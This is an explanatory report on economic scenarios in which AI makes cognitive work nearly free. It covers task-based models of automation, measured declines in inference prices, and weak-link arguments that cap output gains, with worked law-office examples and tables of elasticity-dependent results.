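# Near-Zero-Cost Cognitive Labour: Economic Scenarios for Research and Professional Work

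## What the scenarios assume and the economics they use

Cognitive labour is work that people do mainly by thinking, reading, writing, calculating or deciding, such as reviewing a contract, searching the chemical literature or closing a set of accounts. In the past few years, economists and AI researchers have begun to study how the professions, scientific discovery and the distribution of income would change if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of this work for almost nothing and almost anyone could use it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, reports that published estimates of the effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecasts of the effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic. Some of the disagreement comes from using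 different economic frameworks, and a good deal of it comes from starting with different assumptions.

### Three conditions

The supposition bundles together low cost, generality and availability, and any one of these can fail while the others hold.

Low cost means that one more piece of thinking work costs almost nothing compared with what a person would charge for it. This marginal cost excludes what the developer spent beforehand, so a model that was expensive to build may still meet the condition. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that AI systems are expensive to develop and cheap to replicate, so a company that has trained a model can serve millions more users at little extra expense. Generality means that the same system can do the work of many fields without being rebuilt for each. Availability means that nearly anyone who wants the system can use it at that low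 price, whether or not they belong to the organisation that owns it.

A chess program is cheap and available but not general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists chess, Go and shogi among the tasks at which machines have convincingly surpassed people. Anyone can now run a stronger program than Deep Blue on a phone for free, but it can't help with a contract. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought generality into the discussion. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) compares their effect on the cost of general-purpose cognition with the effect of steam power on the cost of mechanical work.

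A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can be general and openly sold while its hardest work stays out of most people's reach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI work that took a lot of money and computing, such as a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch. It then describes a world in which virtually anyone could launch such a run for a few dollars, and calls the change "Cognitive Industrialization". The scenario keeps AI's present abilities fixed and changes only price and access.

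Lastly, a laboratory could build a model that does the work of lawyers, biologists and programmers for pennies, but let only its own staff use it. The model would be cheap and general but not available, and one firm would collect the gains. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science therefore treats how capable AI becomes as a separate uncertainty from who can use it and at what price. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier while slightly less advanced abilities become commodities. It also separates adoption, or how widely people use AI, from the displacement of workers; an earlier edition had combined the two.

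### Scenario, forecast, thought experiment

A scenario is a path that follows from stated assumptions, with no probability attached. Korinek and colleagues explicitly say that their scenarios are not predictions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page built on the same model, lets visitors enter their own assumptions about AI and see the resulting economy. If a scenario's assumptions are unlikely, so is the scenario, but that does not refute it, and its author may well have thought it unlikely too.

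A forecast, by contrast, commits its author to a view of what is likely. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes one. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and the essay, from January 2026, gives "a decent chance" that AI better than Nobel laureates in most fields will arrive within one to two years, and a very strong chance that it will arrive in the next few. (The hedge did not travel well: Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a strong belief that the world would face it within a year or two.)

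The same essay also contains a thought experiment that ignores how its premise would come about. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. Similarly, in the introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to "suspend disbelief", assume that such a technology exists, and think through what it would mean for their own area of economics. Papers written on those terms can show what would follow from such AI, but they are not evidence that it is coming.

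### The task model

Most of the projections rest on the task model, in which a task is a type of work and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and sales. Either labour or capital, which includes machines and software, can perform each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues apply this rule to each performance of a task, which they call an instance, so a firm may use AI on one contract and a lawyer on the next.

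Let *w* be the lawyer's hourly wage and *r* the machine's hourly rent, and let *a* and *b* be the number of contracts that the lawyer and the machine review in an hour. A contract costs *w/a* if the lawyer reviews it and *r/b* if the machine does. The firm uses the machine when *r/b* is less than *w/a*.

A hypothetical law office has four tasks: legal research, contract review, drafting, and advising clients. Each month the lawyers spend 100 hours on each task at £50 an hour, so each task costs £5,000 and the month's work costs £20,000. Competition keeps the office's fees at that level. For simplicity, the office has no rent or other expenses, so all of its income goes to wages. Its labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is therefore 100 percent. Korinek and colleagues put the labour share for the whole American economy at 60 percent.

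Now software arrives that can review contracts. The table shows the same month's work in four cases.

| Who does the work | Monthly cost | Wages | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers do everything | £20,000 | £20,000 | 100% | none |
| Software reviews all contracts for £4,500 | £19,500 | £15,000 | 77% | 3% |
| Software reviews all contracts for £500 | £15,500 | £15,000 | 97% | 29% |
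| Software reviews 40 in every 100, at the £500 rate | £18,200 | £18,000 | 99% | 10% |

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy or office gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The office produces the same work with fewer inputs, so its TFP rises.

When the software does the reviewing outright, the task is automated and the office pays for it as capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the loss of the task and its £5,000 of wages, which is the same whether the software costs £4,500 or £500. The productivity effect raises demand, because cheaper legal services attract more clients, who need more research, drafting and advice. The lawyers lose a quarter of their work at either price, but the office can cut its fees by only 2.5 percent if the software costs £4,500 and by more than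 a fifth if it costs £500. For a given set of automated tasks, very cheap AI is therefore better for workers than AI that only just undercuts them. However, a lower price also leads firms to automate more tasks.

Some legal work is already sold at low prices. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives an example of falling costs: Garfield AI, a British firm with regulatory approval, offers debt-collection services for about £2.

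The last row of the table adds diffusion, the share of occasions when people use AI for a task it could do. The software is as good and as cheap as in the row above, but the office uses it on only 40 percent of its contracts, so most of the gain disappears.

AI can also make workers more productive at tasks they still perform, which economists call augmentation. If a lawyer with an AI assistant drafts in 50 hours what used to take 100, drafting still belongs to labour, but it takes fewer hours unless the office finds more to draft. New tasks also appear, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. For example, clients might start asking the office to audit the AI tools they use themselves. If the audits take 50 hours a month, they replace half of the 100 hours the office lost in contract review. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, automation on its own always lowers an industry's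 labour share and new tasks always raise it, so the long-run outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

The table assumes that a client needs all four services in fixed proportions. Real buyers can shift between them to some extent, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. When AI makes one task 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, the economy then uses about 5 percent more of it, and total spending on it falls. Tasks with an elasticity below one are complements, and the buyer needs each of them. Above one they are substitutes, and buyers shift towards the cheaper task, which takes a growing share of spending. Some estimates are above one and others below, and the choice of 0.5 goes back to a single estimate across three broad groups of occupations, which is thin support for a number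 on which so much depends.

A widely used shortcut for getting from tasks to the whole economy rests on Hulten's theorem. The proportional gain in TFP is roughly the labour share, times the fraction of labour's tasks that AI affects, times diffusion, times the fall in cost per use, measured as a logarithm. If the office uses the £4,500 software on 40 percent of its contracts, the shortcut gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.105, or about 1 percent, which matches the office's actual saving of £200 on £20,000. With the £500 software, the logarithm is 2.3 and the shortcut gives 23 percent, when the true gain is 10 percent. As the price approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, but the office can never save more than it used to spend. The shortcut therefore overstates the gain from almost-free AI, which is why Korinek and colleagues solve their model exactly.

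### Where the ideas came from

Economists built the task model well before language models existed. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. For example, in a low-productivity country where a lawyer's hour costs £4, a month of contract review by hand costs £400, so a firm would not pay £500 for software to do it.

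In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers could take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as record-keeping and calculation. In tasks whose rules nobody could write down, computers would make people more productive without replacing them. They put medical diagnosis, hypothesis testing and legal writing in this second group, though they wrote that such tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. Their theory could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Language models, however, learn from examples and need no explicit rules, so the lack of such rules no longer keeps computers from doing legal writing.

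*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, working paper 2016, journal version 2018) brought new tasks into the theory. The economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers with the horses that engines made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo replied that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2007 was associated with faster growth in occupations that had new job titles. In the paper's model, automation makes labour cheaper to use, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks. But if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, firms automate everything. Scenarios of almost-free cognitive labour roughly assume that cognitive work will reach that point, and a sufficiently general AI might take the new tasks as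 well.

The assumption in its current form owes most to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It described AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description covers a broad range of abilities but gives no price, and the AI would initially belong to whoever owns the datacentre.

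The economists' fullest response is *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which came out of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, held at Stanford in September 2025. The volume, which the NBER dates to 2026, collects sixteen papers in five parts that run from theory through markets, labour and the production of knowledge to policy. An NBER volume of 2019 dealt mainly with AI that was good at specific tasks. The new one starts from Amodei's country of geniuses, and its contributors reach quite different conclusions. Pascual Restrepo derives a labour share that approaches zero even though people keep some role in the economy. Ben Jones finds that unlimited intelligence would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. The editors also set out a research programme in *A Research Agenda for the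 Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, innovation, income distribution and the transition itself.

### Where projections part ways

People who accept the task model can still disagree about almost everything else, and four assumptions do most of the dividing.

One assumption is about cost. In the office, software at £4,500 would have very different consequences from software at £500, and nobody can be sure that the low price will hold for difficult work. Genewein and colleagues expect costs to fall steeply, but they allow that more advanced AI may need far more computing. They also allow that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheap AI would lead both sides to use more of it.

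Another is deployment: on how many contracts the office actually uses the software, and how soon.

The assumption that authors most often leave implicit concerns verification, which means establishing that work is correct and fit for its purpose before relying on it. Korinek and colleagues describe AI in production with five quantities, none of which is the cost of verification. If an office keeps its lawyers on contract review because it cannot trust the software, this appears in their model only as low diffusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds its theory on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human attention and determines how much of the automated work anyone can safely use.

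The remaining assumption is about whether clients will accept advice from software too or insist on a person. If they insist, advice stays scarce and is what economists call a weak link, a necessary task that limits the office's output however abundant the other three tasks become.

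## What near-zero cost means and how far prices have fallen

When people call AI's thinking nearly free, they may mean any of four costs, and one of these can collapse while another rises.

### Four costs

Developers sell AI by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks list prices from $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. The cheaper model is also much better. But prices for the text a customer sends in range from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, depending on the model.

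A customer who wants a contract reviewed cares more about the cost of the completed task than the price per token. That cost is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, and reasoning models use many because they write out long working before they answer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from 21,024 posted prices and found that reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices fell, so the price per completed task stopped falling.

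The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), using FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27 percent of them right, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens must have cost almost three times as much.

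The all-in cost adds whatever else the customer pays for before the work is usable. Suppose the law office spends its £5,000 a month on reviewing 200 contracts, at half an hour each. It then switches to a model whose tokens cost 20p per contract, or £40 a month. A lawyer spends six minutes on each contract handing it over and checking the result, which comes to £1,000. One review in ten goes wrong and a lawyer redoes it, which adds £500, and keeping the software connected to the office's files costs £300. The monthly bill is now £1,840, down from £5,000. If tokens then became free, it would fall by only another 2 percent.

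The full cost of human work also includes failed attempts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the cost of the human effort in a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that METR's very uncertain estimate was 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. Comparing an hourly wage with a token bill leaves out the cost of failed attempts by both people and AI.

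The opportunity cost of AI work depends on whether the chips have another use. If they would otherwise sit idle, reviewing a contract costs little more than the electricity. If they are fully booked, it costs whatever the next customer would have paid for the same chip time. That customer may be a drug company, or the developer itself, which wants the chips to train its next model.

### Prices at a fixed level of ability

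Most of the evidence for collapsing prices comes from researchers who track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed test score over time. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) used five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that since 2023 the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

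Their best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on it at an average of 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The economist Tabarrok (2026) calculates in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the price fell roughly 725-fold. At the average rate it would have fallen about 47-fold, so this example overstates the general trend.

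Other estimates show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens each model used, and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The annual decline was 31-fold for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half.

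Part of the gap arises because the researchers count different models' prices. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model that reaches the score, while Zhu fits a trend through the whole market. Gundlach and colleagues used both approaches on competition mathematics. They found that the price fell almost 12-fold a year among the best-value models and 7-fold among all models.

Benchmark scores can also mislead, because a model's training data may have included the questions. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks flagged for this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index's annual change shifted by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the decline it was measuring. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from data up to early 2025, that the token price of reaching a fixed score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. It has since called that estimate less than ideal, partly because it ignored how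 many tokens newer models use.

A buyer has to keep changing models to benefit from these price falls. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that developers almost never change a model's price after release. Zhu tracked the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell by about 10 percent a year. The choice of seller matters too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found two models with the same overall score that cost $0.55 and $1.23 per task. The law office would have to compare models every few months and test each new one on the office's own contracts, which would add to the all-in cost and offset some of the saving.

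### Why the best AI still costs more

The newest AI abilities are getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of computation falls tenfold, but one more percentage point of performance takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

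Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, found signs of the same thing in software work. METR rates AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, by their time horizon, the length of task they complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate an "hourly" cost, which is the agent's cost for a task at its time horizon divided by the hours a person would need.

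A human engineer cost $120 an hour on this chart. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, for work that fails half the time. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices were estimates that might be several times too high.

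The hourly figures may also be too high because the chart shows the budget allowed for each attempt. To reach a two-hour horizon, a model also has to succeed at some much longer tasks, and the budget must cover the most expensive of those. Dividing it by two hours therefore overstates what a two-hour task costs. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only about $1.29 at going token prices. The total cost of the longest tasks has risen because the tasks are longer, but it is doubtful that the cost per hour of human work replaced has risen.

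Ord's finding does not contradict Epoch AI's, because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman keep the score fixed and let the model change. Ord compares models that were each among the best when they came out, and Epoch AI replied that this misses how cheap the same work becomes afterwards. In its example, copying a complicated web interface costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same copy costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. By then developers will probably be charging $50,000 for something harder.

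Prices across the market in 2026 also rise with ability. In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task. The model scored about 51 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. In September, every model that scored 59 or more cost at least $0.55 per task, and three that scored 61 cost between $0.94 and $1.23. The leading coding agents cost over $4 per task, while cheaper ones cost under $0.50, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis.

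### A billion-dollar job for a thousand dollars

The expectation that today's most expensive AI work will become a commodity rests largely on one projection, by Genewein and colleagues. They combine two trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better software cuts the computing needed for a given job to about a third. Together, these cut the cost of the job about 4.5-fold a year, which they round down to fourfold. They leave out the growth in investment, so the projection would hold even if the spending boom ended.

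If the price falls by a factor of four each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion divided by 4 to the power *n* after *n* years. That is about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten. The table shows the same calculation for other measured rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
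| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | $41 million | $14 million | $5 million |
| 2-fold | Zhu, whole market, rounded | $16 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 4-fold | Genewein and colleagues | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman, five benchmarks | $207 | $1 | under 1 cent |

The projection assumes that the trend will last. Its threefold software gain at the time of use comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated it for open-weight (downloadable) models. Their data cover 19 months, and the 90 percent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond runs from about 1.5 to 6.8. Genewein and colleagues cite similar gains in training efficiency over a decade, which is stronger evidence, but for training models rather than using them.

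Epoch AI gives reasons to expect the price decline to slow. Much of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Below some size, a model probably can't be a good general agent however well developers train it, and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. If the fourfold annual decline stopped after five years, the billion-dollar job would cost about $1 million, which a company might pay for an important project but an individual would not.

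The projection also assumes that the job stays the same. That is reasonable for a standard contract, since next year's contracts will be about as hard as this year's. It is less reasonable for research, because part of the value of a billion-dollar run lies in getting the result first, and nobody needs to buy the same proof again ten years later. Work of equal difficulty on new problems does become cheap. Most of the measured rates also come from short questions, which are a poor guide to long projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to repair real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had so little data that they could not rule out no progress at all.

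Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a commodity, with standard products and interchangeable suppliers, even if their estimates are off by some orders of magnitude. This conclusion is more modest than the thousand-dollar figure suggests, and it holds up well for everyday tasks. Even if prices only halved each year, work that costs $100 today would cost about 10 cents in ten years.

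### When chips are scarce

However cheap each job becomes, it still needs chips to run on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Since each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, the supply of computing would grow a little under fourfold a year. They acknowledge that investment may not keep up that pace much longer, in which case the supply would grow far more slowly.

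If software also cut the computing per task threefold, the world's chips could do about 11 times as much of the same work as a year earlier. But a 13-fold fall in price might well raise use by more than 11-fold, especially once agents run day and night, and people who move to newer models may need more computing for each task. If demand outgrew capacity, sellers would have to raise prices, cap use or make customers wait. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. Even this upper bound, which assumes the agents run on cheap models, is only about one agent for every four people.

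A shortage of computing would affect some work more than others. Suppose an hour on a server is enough to review 1,000 contracts, and a drug company will pay £40 for that hour. Nobody will then sell a review for less than 4p. A law office whose own lawyers cost £25 per contract will hardly notice, but a student who wants an agent to work all week for pennies will be priced out. Large research runs would be affected most because they need the most computing. Genewein and colleagues add that developers may keep much of the new capacity for AI research or for generating training data. The same bidding for chips could also set a limit on wages for work that AI can do.

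### Why spending rises as prices fall

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, estimates that a given level of AI costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and predicts that people will spend more on AI as a result. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the price falls to a tenth and use grows 20-fold, for example, spending doubles.

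This is compatible with the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. Under that elasticity, people spend less on a task when it gets cheaper, but total spending on AI can still rise. When the law office hands contract review to software that costs £500, its spending on that task falls from £5,000 to £500, while its spending on AI rises from nothing to £500. Across the economy, spending on AI can grow as long as enough tasks keep moving from people to machines, even though each task gets cheaper after it moves. Once most tasks have moved, further growth would depend on new uses or on buyers paying more for better models.

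There is already a good deal of trading up to more capable models. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching any given score fell, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) describes a model that scored three points more than its predecessor and cost more per task. Stewart also notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply, although OpenAI does not have to pay retail prices for its own models.

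## Why free cognitive work would not make output unlimited

Even if AI's cognitive work were free, other tasks would still limit how much an economy could produce. A phone company with free designers and copywriters would still have to make the chips, ship the phones and run the shops, and these tasks would limit how many phones it could sell. They are its weak links, as in the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-ring seals had turned brittle in the cold. Aghion, Jones and Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest form of automation.

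The plainest statement of the argument comes from Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, and the economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. (Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. The essay was already in proof when the company got in touch.)

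### The premises

The argument holds only if output requires many different tasks, the tasks are complements, and people keep doing some of them while getting better at those only slowly.

Hardly anyone disputes that output requires many tasks. Whether those tasks are complements depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which has to be measured. Part of the evidence that people improve slowly is a thought experiment. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how much better a college graduate today would be than a 1950 graduate at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. They think the difference is probably small. Critics mostly dispute that people will keep any essential tasks.

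Complementarity also means that damage to one link can do great harm. Jones therefore warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its harms, for example if somebody uses it to break into the financial system.

### What happens when tasks become free

Let *s* be the elasticity of substitution, and let *m* stand for (1 − *s*)/*s*. Measure the quantity *Q* of each task so that today's quantity is 1, and let *a* be the share of income that the task earns today. Output relative to today is then

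Y = (a₁Q₁^(−m) + a₂Q₂^(−m) + …)^(−1/m)

At an elasticity of 0.5, *m* equals 1 and output is 1/(a₁/Q₁ + a₂/Q₂ + …). This works like the average speed of a journey with several legs. Even if the train were infinitely fast, the time spent walking to the station would limit the average speed.

Now suppose that tasks earning a share *x* of income become free and as plentiful as anyone wants. Their quantities go to infinity, their terms go to zero, and the sum inside the brackets falls from 1 to 1 − *x*. If all the other inputs stay as they were, output rises by the factor

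(1 − x)^(−s/(1 − s))

which at an elasticity of 0.5 is just 1/(1 − *x*). Unlike Hulten's shortcut, this calculation has a ceiling.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. For cognitive work as a whole, suppose that cognitive jobs make up 62.4 percent of employment and that labour earns 60 percent of income. Cognitive work then earns about 37.4 percent of income, and making all of it free would raise output 1.6-fold. (Cognitive jobs tend to pay more than average, so the true share is probably higher.)

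That calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If labour were the only input and they spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would get 1/(1 − *x*) times as much labour. Output would also be multiplied by this factor, which changes the power in the formula to −1/(1 − *s*). Free cognitive work would then raise output 2.6-fold. The law office's fixed proportions mean an elasticity of zero. If contract review were free and the reviewers moved to the other three tasks, the same lawyers could do a third more work.

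The 2.6 figure does not account for capital. If capital earns the other 40 percent of income and does not grow, while the displaced workers take up the remaining manual and personal work, the same method gives a figure of about 2.1. Firms would also build more capital over time, which would raise output further, but retraining displaced workers, for example translators as electricians, would take time.

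The formula also treats every task separately, but real work often runs in sequences. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps. Gains therefore arrive in jumps, when AI becomes able to take over a longer run of steps. Such an economy could show little effect from AI for years and then change quickly.

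The gains could still be large. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. By the same arithmetic, a 1.6-fold gain over 15 years would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth, and a 2.6-fold gain more than 6. But the boost would end once all cognitive work was free, unless something else also changed.

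### The dispute over the elasticity

When the elasticity exceeds one, *m* is negative and the terms for the free tasks grow without limit. The law office's clients would then accept more and more contract reviews in place of advice, so one abundant service could raise the office's output indefinitely. If software became a million times as plentiful and nothing else changed, output would rise by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 32 percent at an elasticity of one, and to about 440 times its original level at an elasticity of two.

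Even below one, the results are very sensitive. The table gives the increase in output when tasks become entirely free.

| Elasticity | Software free (2% of income) | All cognitive work free (37.4%), other inputs fixed | All cognitive work free, workers move (labour the only input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.75 | 6% | 4.1-fold | 6.5-fold |
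| 0.9 | 20% | 68-fold | 109-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, drawing on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. A review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because some of the measured ease of replacing workers comes from moving whole tasks to machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which is compatible with this evidence but towards the high end.

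Their other evidence comes from computers. The share of American business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If tasks were substitutes, buyers would have shifted towards computing as it got cheaper, and its share would probably have grown. This is decent evidence for an elasticity of substitution below one, though the series mostly predates the boom in AI datacentres, and computing is only one kind of input.

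Modest changes in the assumptions can alter the estimated gain in output considerably. With an elasticity of 0.3, and cognitive work earning a third of income, Jones and Tonetti calculate that free cognitive work would raise output by only 18 percent. On the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Timothy Taylor reports a gain of 19 percent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, but at an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

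The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant when work becomes free, and better estimates would not show whether it does. Economists measure the elasticity from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of the work costs nothing.

### What seventy years of automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti test the weak-link account against American history. The NBER issued their paper in November 2026, but the figures here come from the March draft, which carried a warning that they might change.

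In their model, replacing a worker with a machine does not itself raise productivity, because the switch happens when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

To measure this, they first estimated how many tasks machines had taken over. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and rated how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

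The productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year, after adjusting for labour's share of income. Automation contributed to this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, it contributed 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth combined. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

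Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines and people had improved at their actual rates but machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but people's slower improvement at the rest would have limited growth. This suggests that making AI cheaper at what it already does matters less for growth than extending it to new kinds of work.

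The measurement behind this argument is much weaker than its logic. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. At ChatGPT's rate, the freeze would have eliminated 57 percent of TFP growth with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, so in the second case TFP would have fallen. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more, said the freeze would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and called their use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in the results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributed "around half" of past growth to automation.

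They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is plausible, but they have not tested it.

### Running the model forward

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which automation and research speed each other up. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

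If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. If instead machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth of 13 percent by 2040 in this case.

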